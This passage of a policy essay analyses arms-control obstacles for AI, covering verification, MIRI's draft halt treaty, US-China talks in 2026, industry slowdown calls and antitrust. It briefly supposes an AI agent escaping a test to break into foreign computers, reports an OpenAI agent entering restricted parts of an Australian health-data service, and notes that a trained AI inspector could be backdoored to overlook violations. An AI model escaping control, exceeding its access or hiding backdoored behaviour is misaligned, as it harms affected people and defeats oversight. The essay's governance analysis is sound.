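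A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state had complied would avoid the problem, and some people hope AI could do this job. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and Iraq had good reason to distrust the weapons inspectors sent there.

### When permitted and forbidden uses look alike

The same difficulty is worse for some technologies than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. When military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors must look closely to detect cheating. When a technology is used throughout the military and industry, close inspection also reveals secrets about much else. Together, these two properties explain much of what states have managed to agree on.

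| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that restrict what inspectors see |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: intrusive inspections that states accept | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections have to be thorough because the same plants can make material for reactors or bombs. States accept them because an inspector at a reactor learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are so widely used that thorough inspections would expose other military secrets. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

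A technology can also move into the dead zone. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. By the late 1970s both countries used satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian, and three rounds of talks failed.

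Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". They argue that military and civilian AI will probably look the same from outside, and that the differences will lie in code that neither armies nor companies want to show. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they possess, but acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. Responding late may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but not for an irreversible loss of control over AI.

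Vaynman and Volpe extrapolate to AI, which is not among their 24 technologies. Their rules exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons, as electricity does. They also have military uses of AI in mind. An agreement to prevent loss of control could cover every training run above a certain size, whoever carries it out, so it would not have to distinguish military from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell from ordinary civilian AI. These points answer the half of Vaynman and Volpe's argument that concerns telling military and civilian uses apart. The other half still applies, because the data centres that inspectors would visit also serve companies, governments and armies.

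The two studies, both co-written by Vaynman, differ on why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, when they set the first limits on long-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the Soviet missiles' move into silos from launch pads like those used for space rockets. Both changes probably helped. By analogy, an AI agreement might become easier to reach if states found better ways to monitor computing from a distance or kept permitted work in places where it looks different from forbidden work.

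### What inspectors could check

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares how well inspections have worked under three kinds of nuclear treaty: those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and those banning tests. The strongest monitoring system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure, though states have rarely put these systems to a serious test.

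Weaker inspection systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency's ordinary inspections concentrated on plants that states had declared, and missed secret facilities built by Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a declared plant. AI inspectors could likewise check a data centre that its owner had declared, but would depend mainly on intelligence agencies to find a hidden one.

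Baker is cautiously optimistic about checking AI development that requires thousands of specialised chips. States would have to reveal where their data centres are, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear weapons. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones, or less. This optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check what a chip has been doing without exposing its owner's data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could quickly extend. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker adds that governments may be less willing to accept intrusive inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons because they have treated AI risks as less urgent.

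The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the text of a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

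- Above 10²⁴ operations, the treaty bans training. Some well-known models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, used about four times as many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. An unmonitored group could therefore break the rules, but only slowly.

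Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track, because few companies can make them. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running models that already exist, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. At first they would need continuous access to the machines. Later, tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might do some of this checking.

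Algorithms are much harder to control. Researchers can come up with ideas without any chips and can test many of those ideas on only a few chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some AI research and enforce the ban through interviews, intelligence and protection for whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. But this kind of enforcement is far less reliable than counting missiles, and it would fail if some other approach to AI needed far less computing power.

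Inspectors also cannot measure the safety of an AI system. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspections depend on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat. For example, inspectors told two nearly identical Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no comparable test that detects a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to understand how trained models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

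Contrary to the usual ranking of the two agreements, a halt to AI development is in some ways easier to verify than a safety standard. A halt requires more of the parties, but much of it concerns things inspectors can count, such as chips and operations. Inspectors could easily check whether developers had run the tests a standard required, but a model could pass them and still be dangerous. Nobody yet knows how to verify compliance with a standard that requires the model itself to be safe.

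### What each side gives up

Even perfect inspections would not help if a state preferred to keep its weapons. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that one should ask whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement.

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: to disarm, to stabilise the military balance and to gain an advantage. Governments often pursue all three at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty on missile defence. A government seeking an advantage will try to limit the weapons in which its rival is ahead, which the rival has good reason to resist. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, so the wish for an advantage cannot by itself explain why agreements are rare.

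Trachtenberg (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and its rivals want to change it. The Cold War treaties count against so strong a claim, because the Soviet Union was not satisfied with the existing order either.

Trachtenberg's argument applies only weakly to a standard that prevents loss of control, because even a government that wants to overturn the international order does not want to lose its power to a machine. A government that accepts the standard risks falling behind if its rival cheats, but it keeps the technology. In this respect, AI safety standards are easier to agree on than almost any weapons limit.

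A halt requires both sides to give up the most valuable thing they are competing for. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty. If the parties instead set the limit at the level of the best American models, China might see the agreement as a way to keep it behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues. They think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because the plan would have preserved American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. They doubt that the major powers yet share a comparable understanding of AI.

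### Technology in return for restraint

A state that is behind might give up the race if it got something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model such a bargain between a leader and a laggard. In each period, both states decide whether to pay for AI research, which may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that harms them both. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage.

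Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and each state goes back to pursuing its own interest, which usually means racing. The laggard gets free technology, the leader is sure to finish first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

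The leader could offer money instead of technology, but the laggard might not trust the offer. If the laggard stops research and receives no technology, it falls further behind each year. Eventually it can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and keep racing. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard stays close enough to threaten to catch up, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

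When each discovery is valuable in itself, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is only one discovery, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. High stakes can make the bargain easier, because a leader with more to lose will share to avoid even a small chance of defeat. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the bargain failed at every gap.

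They also found that the deal can survive without good inspections. Even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, cheating isn't worthwhile when transformative AI is probably far away, or when accidents are likely and would do serious damage.

The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After states without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, the superpowers added promises of civilian nuclear technology. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a debate over whether sharing peaceful technology has done more harm than good, and Stafford and Trager acknowledge evidence that states which received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

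The laggard would have to concede more in the AI version than in the nuclear treaty, because it must accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first. A government that thinks this threatens its survival may refuse whatever it is offered in return. The leader would continue development without the pressure of a close competitor, which should leave more time for safety, but the model does not include spending on safety. The two sides would also have to decide what to share. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

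### How many states have to agree

Most limits on large nuclear arsenals had only two parties. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which gave each a reason to negotiate with the other. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has nearly 190 member states, which decide by consensus.

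AI currently looks more like the nuclear case, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues propose a small council led by these two countries. They expect most other countries to follow, either to gain access to permitted AI or under pressure from sanctions. Both governments would also have to control private companies. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies are leading the development of AI. This complicates negotiations, though national laws could bind the companies.

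Whether an agreement between the United States and China is enough depends on how long it needs to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. That may be long enough for a temporary slowdown, but a halt lasting decades would need nearly every country to take part. Controls on chips could keep other countries from catching up, much as controls on nuclear materials do, but they would also create a privileged group of countries, which many states already resent in the nuclear system.

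### Technology that outruns negotiations

Arms control talks are slow. The superpowers began discussing intermediate-range missiles in 1980 and signed the treaty in 1987. Nuclear weapons changed so little over such a period that the negotiators finished with roughly the same problem they started with. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI may have changed substantially before negotiators reach agreement.

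Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve at about the rate Carlsmith used, so that a given level of ability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before. After four years, a model that took 10²⁴ operations at the start would take 1/81 as many, or about 1.2 × 10²², which is close to the level below which their treaty requires no monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. If the trend continued long enough, even home computers could become dangerous, and monitoring those would be impractical and, in Scher and colleagues' view, unacceptable.

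This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. If the research ban worked, a halt would stop most of the progress that would make its rules obsolete. Safety standards let AI keep improving, so the parties would have to keep revising the standards. A council with the power to change the tests and thresholds could do this without a new treaty each time.

Delaying a halt, though, makes it harder to achieve. More chips spread around the world, and governments may start to build secret data centres. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, limiting training is no longer enough, and inspectors also have to monitor how people use the model. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones as political support grows. Fujimoto and Benz also see a role for early transparency measures, since they think it may be too soon for formal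 limits on military AI.

### How much cheating an agreement can survive

A few hidden warheads make little difference between states that have thousands. Stafford and Trager explain that once a country can destroy its enemy even after suffering an attack, it gains little from being able to do so twice. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because the first few weapons change the balance of power much more than the hundred-and-first.

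A halt on superintelligence resembles the complete ban because one successful secret project might defeat its purpose, either by giving its owner a decisive advantage or by losing control of its AI. Under safety standards, one careless project could be just as catastrophic, but developers are less tempted to cheat because none of them wants an accident that a skipped test might have prevented.

Agreement may be possible even when the temptation to cheat is large. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could reach a deal however much either might gain by cheating, if inspections revealed only whether each was complying. With perfect monitoring, each state would see a violation by the other at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing. The practical problem is to get close to perfect monitoring without giving away secrets.

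How long a secret project takes matters as much as how good the inspections are. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 10% chance each month of discovering it. A project that takes two years then has only an 8% chance of staying hidden, while one that takes six months has a 53% chance. Limits on chips help by slowing down cheating. Better algorithms speed it up again, and so does a large stock of existing chips that a government could seize. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build a new AI industry. Their proposed treaty leaves the chips in place to preserve the benefits of current AI, and they accept that a state that broke it would therefore need less time.

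### The six causes compared

The table shows how serious each obstacle looks in the four cases. The ratings are judgments, and those for AI hold only as long as training needs many specialised chips.

| Obstacle | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI safety standards | AI halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections expose secrets | Moderate | Serious: drug companies and defence research | Serious if inspectors need access to the model | Mild if chips are off, serious if permitted AI keeps running |
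| Permitted and forbidden uses look alike | Moderate: similar materials, but few uses | Serious | Serious: a dangerous model may pass its tests | Moderate for large training runs, serious for research |
| Advantage given up | Large for the first weapons, small for extra ones | Small for most armies | Small | Very large |
| Number of parties | Two for most past limits, now three | Nearly 190 | Two at first | Two at first, eventually nearly all |
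| Technology outruns negotiations | Mild | Serious | Serious: rules need constant revision | Serious before it starts, milder if research stops |
| Little room for cheating | Mild for limits, serious for a complete ban | Serious: a small laboratory may be enough | Serious, but with less temptation | Very serious |

AI safety standards look easier to agree on than nuclear limits, mainly because each side gives up so little, but harder in that inspectors can't yet measure the safety they are meant to secure. A halt to AI development would be easier to define than safety standards, and probably easier to check as long as training needs huge data centres. But rivals would have to give up far more and would have less room for error.

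Vaynman and Volpe think information problems will block controls on AI, while Baker thinks preparation could reduce those problems to a level that states have managed before. They disagree partly because they are considering different agreements. Vaynman and Volpe are right to doubt that states will open up their military AI to each other, but Baker's case for monitoring large training runs does not require that. The more important uncertainty is how long dangerous AI will need large numbers of chips. If it soon needs only a few, AI will resemble biological weapons, and pessimism about arms control will apply almost unchanged. As long as it needs thousands, premise 4 is too sweeping, especially for a temporary slowdown between the United States and China.

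## What have rival AI powers and companies agreed so far?

Rivals have achieved little on AI so far, which fits the view that the obstacles to arms control also block agreement on AI, but they have barely started. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, and the lack of a treaty after two and a half years is weak evidence that none is possible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limit on nuclear testing 14 years after the first Soviet test, and their first limit on arsenals nine years after that.

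Rivals can agree to talk, which commits them to nothing. They can agree on a procedure, such as warning each other of accidents, which leaves each side free to build what it likes. Or they can accept a binding restraint, a promise not to do something they otherwise could. As of December 2026, the United States and China have talked about AI and agreed in outline on one procedure, but they have accepted no binding restraint on developing AI.

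### From Geneva to Washington

The 2024 talks in Geneva went badly from the start. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China also seemed to treat the dialogue as another way to steady relations with the United States, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

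Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The two countries then went more than two years without official talks on AI, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable given how fast the technology was advancing.

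Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try talks on AI again. Their officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that he and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Bessent hoped the two sides would agree on what the main dangers are, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞.

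Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later, and both governments then published their versions of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Each has one sentence setting up a dialogue on risks and benefits, one giving the time of the next exchange and one on a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

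They also differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title "Super Intelligence Dialogue" doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

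Just before the visit, each side suspected that warnings about AI were a trick to help the other. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China the advantage, while Chinese state-backed media called the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "fearmongering" meant to give the United States the advantage. Both governments have since softened their tone, but a government will not give up much to avoid a danger it thinks its rival invented.

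### The November round

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither topic appeared in China's public summary of the September agreement. The plan also included no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

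Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed AI and favoured at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a small change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. But on the day of the meeting he also said that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

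According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on the security risks of AI so that it always stays under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or a session of the dialogue.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri 2026), an article by a legal scholar published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as due that month. By 5 December neither government appears to have announced a separate session or published a result. They may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

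### The incident channel and the hotline of 1963

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the U.S. and Chinese governments have agreed on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has publicly said who would staff it, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government has said the channel is working yet.

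These gaps could be dangerous. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into computers in China, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American machines and might take it for an attack. A prompt warning could prevent that mistake, but only if Washington knew about the escape and thought it serious enough to report, and Beijing believed the warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche raised a similar concern in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that the countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

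Washington might not learn of an AI incident in time to warn another government over a hotline, because the company responsible might not have told either government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into parts of an Australian government health-data service that were closed to the public. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

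The obvious precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link. It specified a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, the equipment each side would supply and how they would share the cost. Each government also promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. As published, the AI agreement of September 2026 has none of this detail.

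On 5 August 1963, soon after the hotline memorandum, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the first nuclear limit, a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The precedent is less encouraging than this timing suggests, because the hotline can hardly have produced the treaty. The hotline did not open until 30 August, and the test-ban talks had begun in 1958. More likely, the Cuban crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments into agreeing to both. The first limits on arsenals followed only in 1972.

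Other hotlines have not led to limits. India and Pakistan have had direct lines for decades and have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. The United States and China already have a link between their defence ministries, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. A hotline makes it easier for leaders to talk if they want to and can reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, but it is weak evidence that they will accept limits later.

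An agreement of September 1971 is a closer match for the AI channel. The superpowers promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. This gave officials a rule about what to report, which the hotline had lacked. The same rule would be harder to write for AI, since everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion but experts may disagree about whether an AI system has escaped control or is faulty. The agreement also came eight years after the hotline, and AI might be a very different technology eight years from now.

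Abiri points out that even a good alert system works only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would be the beginning of a safety standard. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in EconoTimes, proposes a more modest start, in which the two sides exchange technical information that isn't sensitive. He warns that distrust could hinder even that.

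### Human control of military AI

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He considered the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

Bessent first said that the agreement covered "any military decisions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second version allows much more. Under it, a commander could order an attack and then let a swarm of drones choose its own targets, because a human was involved in launching the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

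Biden and Xi both affirmed the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is broader, but the public evidence for it comes almost entirely from one side. Xi's published remarks include the general principle that AI should stay under human control, but no military rule.

No outsider could check either promise, since compliance would depend on secret military code. Both governments also gave up little, since neither wants a machine to start a war on its behalf and each would probably have kept a human in charge of its most important decisions anyway. The promises could still be useful, because a rival who expects humans to be in command may be slower to panic. But they deal with weapons in use, and a loss of control over AI could begin in a company's data centre without any military decision.

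### Two sets of talks at once

Trump and Xi were discussing nuclear weapons in the same months as AI, which gives a rough test of whether AI is the harder subject. In Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risk but gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

| In December 2026 | AI | Nuclear weapons |
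|---|---|---|
| **Talk** | US-China dialogue: one session in September, a second due in November | Three-way dialogue promised in November, no date |
| **Procedure** | US-China incident channel agreed in September, no public rules | Hotline and accident agreement between Washington and Moscow, from 1963 and 1971 |
| **Binding restraint** | None between the rivals | Ban on spreading the bomb and on most kinds of test, but no limit on the size of any arsenal |

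Since the spring, talks between the United States and China have moved faster on AI than on nuclear weapons. The two countries have held a session on AI and agreed to set up a channel. Their last formal meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023. In September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). There are still far more nuclear agreements, because treaties from the 1960s remain in force.

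This comparison counts a little against premise 4 of the consistency objection. The United States and China have arranged a meeting about AI, though they cannot arrange one about warheads. But they have agreed only on things that demand almost no sacrifice from either, and the United States tightened its controls on the chips China can use in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. The talks have not yet reached the point where arms control usually fails, when one side has to give something up.

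### Calls for a slowdown from inside the industry

AI companies have made more promises than governments have. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks. Each promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The commitments nominally restrain companies in both China and the United States, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has passed them, and no one can penalise a company that changes its mind. Such commitments are easy to abandon, as Anthropic showed in February 2026 when it dropped its own promise to pause.

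Pressure for something stronger grew during 2026, at first from employees of AI companies, who do not control what their companies do. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. These tools would include ways to check what others are doing, but the signatories did not say when anyone should use them to slow down. Building the tools first is sensible, because a pause cannot hold if the parties have no way to verify it.

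In September Amodei called for a slowdown. He argued that it would need cooperation between the United States and China, but warned that China must not become the dominant AI power. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), the heads of three other leading American developers backed the call: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI.

Amodei set out the details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block a risky training run. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules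 to suit themselves.

Each wait is short, but two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, would total six months, about as long as Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up. American developers would keep working during the waits, so they would lose less time than that. But a rule that applied to every new generation of models could still use up most of their lead within a few generations unless China adopted something similar. Amodei's plan could begin as a domestic law, but to last, it would probably need an international agreement, which is unlikely according to the consistency objection.

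### The antitrust problem

American companies that want to slow AI development together face an obstacle that states do not, which is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule against an agreement that does nothing but limit output without weighing its benefits. A private agreement between two developers to delay their next models could fall into that category.

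AI companies that agreed to limit competition could not rely on safety as an excuse. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger. A company would have to argue something close to that about a race to build AI. Agreements on technical safety standards have a better chance, because courts normally weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for a law.

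On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their executives' public support for slowing down AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Rivals who publicly say the industry should slow down have not obviously agreed to do so, and asking for a law is usually lawful. But the suit may make company lawyers nervous about the private meetings where companies would have to work out the terms of a pause.

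Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, since companies can already share test methods and warn each other about security threats, but agreeing on a delay is legally much riskier. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption and favoured guidance from regulators. An exemption could shield companies trying to keep prices high or newcomers out. Guidance would be easier to withdraw if companies abused it, but it would not necessarily stop private plaintiffs from suing.

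### Could four people settle it?

*An easy coordination problem?*, Grace's April 2026 essay, asks why the heads of AI companies do not arrange a pause, meaning Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei. All four are rich, clever and extremely well connected, and Grace notes that one was on a team that won a world championship in the negotiation game Diplomacy. If the four decided together that they wanted a pause, Grace thinks they would probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police it.

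China's leader would have to agree too, and Grace asks what exactly would stop him. The executives may have no way to reach him, he may refuse to talk to them, or they may have nothing he wants. He might also build AI however dangerous it was to his own country. Grace lists these possibilities because each is a specific problem that capable people could investigate, while the phrase "arms race" can make an agreement sound hopeless before anyone has tried to reach one.

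This argument got a partial test five months later, when all four executives publicly backed a slowdown but no pause followed. Grace could fairly reply that backing a slowdown in public is very different from negotiating one. There is no public sign that the four have negotiated what they would stop, for how long, and how they would check compliance.

The best answer to Grace is that the four could make a bargain but could not bind the people able to replace them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within days. The staff were defending Altman then, but they could make the same threat against a chief executive who stopped the work they had joined to do. Investors could also move their money. Developers outside the bargain, in China and elsewhere, are a few months behind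 and would carry on. Only governments can stop them, and the American president has said he will not allow strong regulation.

This answer explains why four people could not arrange a long pause by themselves, but not why they have not arranged a short one or put a joint verification plan before both governments. Bessent said in September that the laboratories can slow down whenever they like. Each company can do so alone, though it would fall behind the others. To slow down together without risking another lawsuit, the companies would first need official guidance, an exemption or a law that applied to all of them.

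## Could AI supply the agreement that states cannot reach?

Rivals have so far agreed on almost nothing that would restrain AI. A defender of the technological-exit argument can reply that in every past attempt at arms control, people inspected, bargained and enforced, and that AI will soon do these jobs better. If so, premise 4 of the consistency objection fails, because the old obstacles would no longer block agreement.

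Rivals need an agreement before anyone builds an AI that could escape control. If only an AI that powerful could bring about the agreement, relying on AI for it is circular, because the rivals would have to survive the race before getting the help meant to make it safe. Weaker AI, available now or soon, could help before then.

### An inspector that keeps secrets

States often refuse inspections because inspectors learn too much, as Coe and Vaynman argued. An AI inspector could report only whether the host was complying. Two rival governments might agree on a program, examine it and install it on sealed computers inside each other's data centres. The program would read the records of every training run, send out a yes or a no, and erase the rest.

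An AI program would not need to be superintelligent to help verify an agreement, but both sides would have to trust it. Whoever trained it could teach it to overlook one kind of violation, and nobody can yet examine a trained model closely enough to rule that out. The host could also feed it false records. Experts on both sides could check every line of a simple program that only counts operations, so it might be more useful than a trained model. A program running in a declared data centre also cannot detect a hidden data centre, although AI could help analysts search satellite images and electricity records for one.

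### The American proposal on biological weapons

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, with the help of an AI verification system that "everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the last verification plan in 2001. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, published on the Carnegie Endowment's website, Fluegel (2025) urged the convention's members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details. Fluegel noted that Russia had quickly called the proposal "brilliant".

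There were few details to analyse. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by someone who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House published no plan. When the convention's working group met that December, the United States held a lunchtime event on the idea but submitted no paper. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

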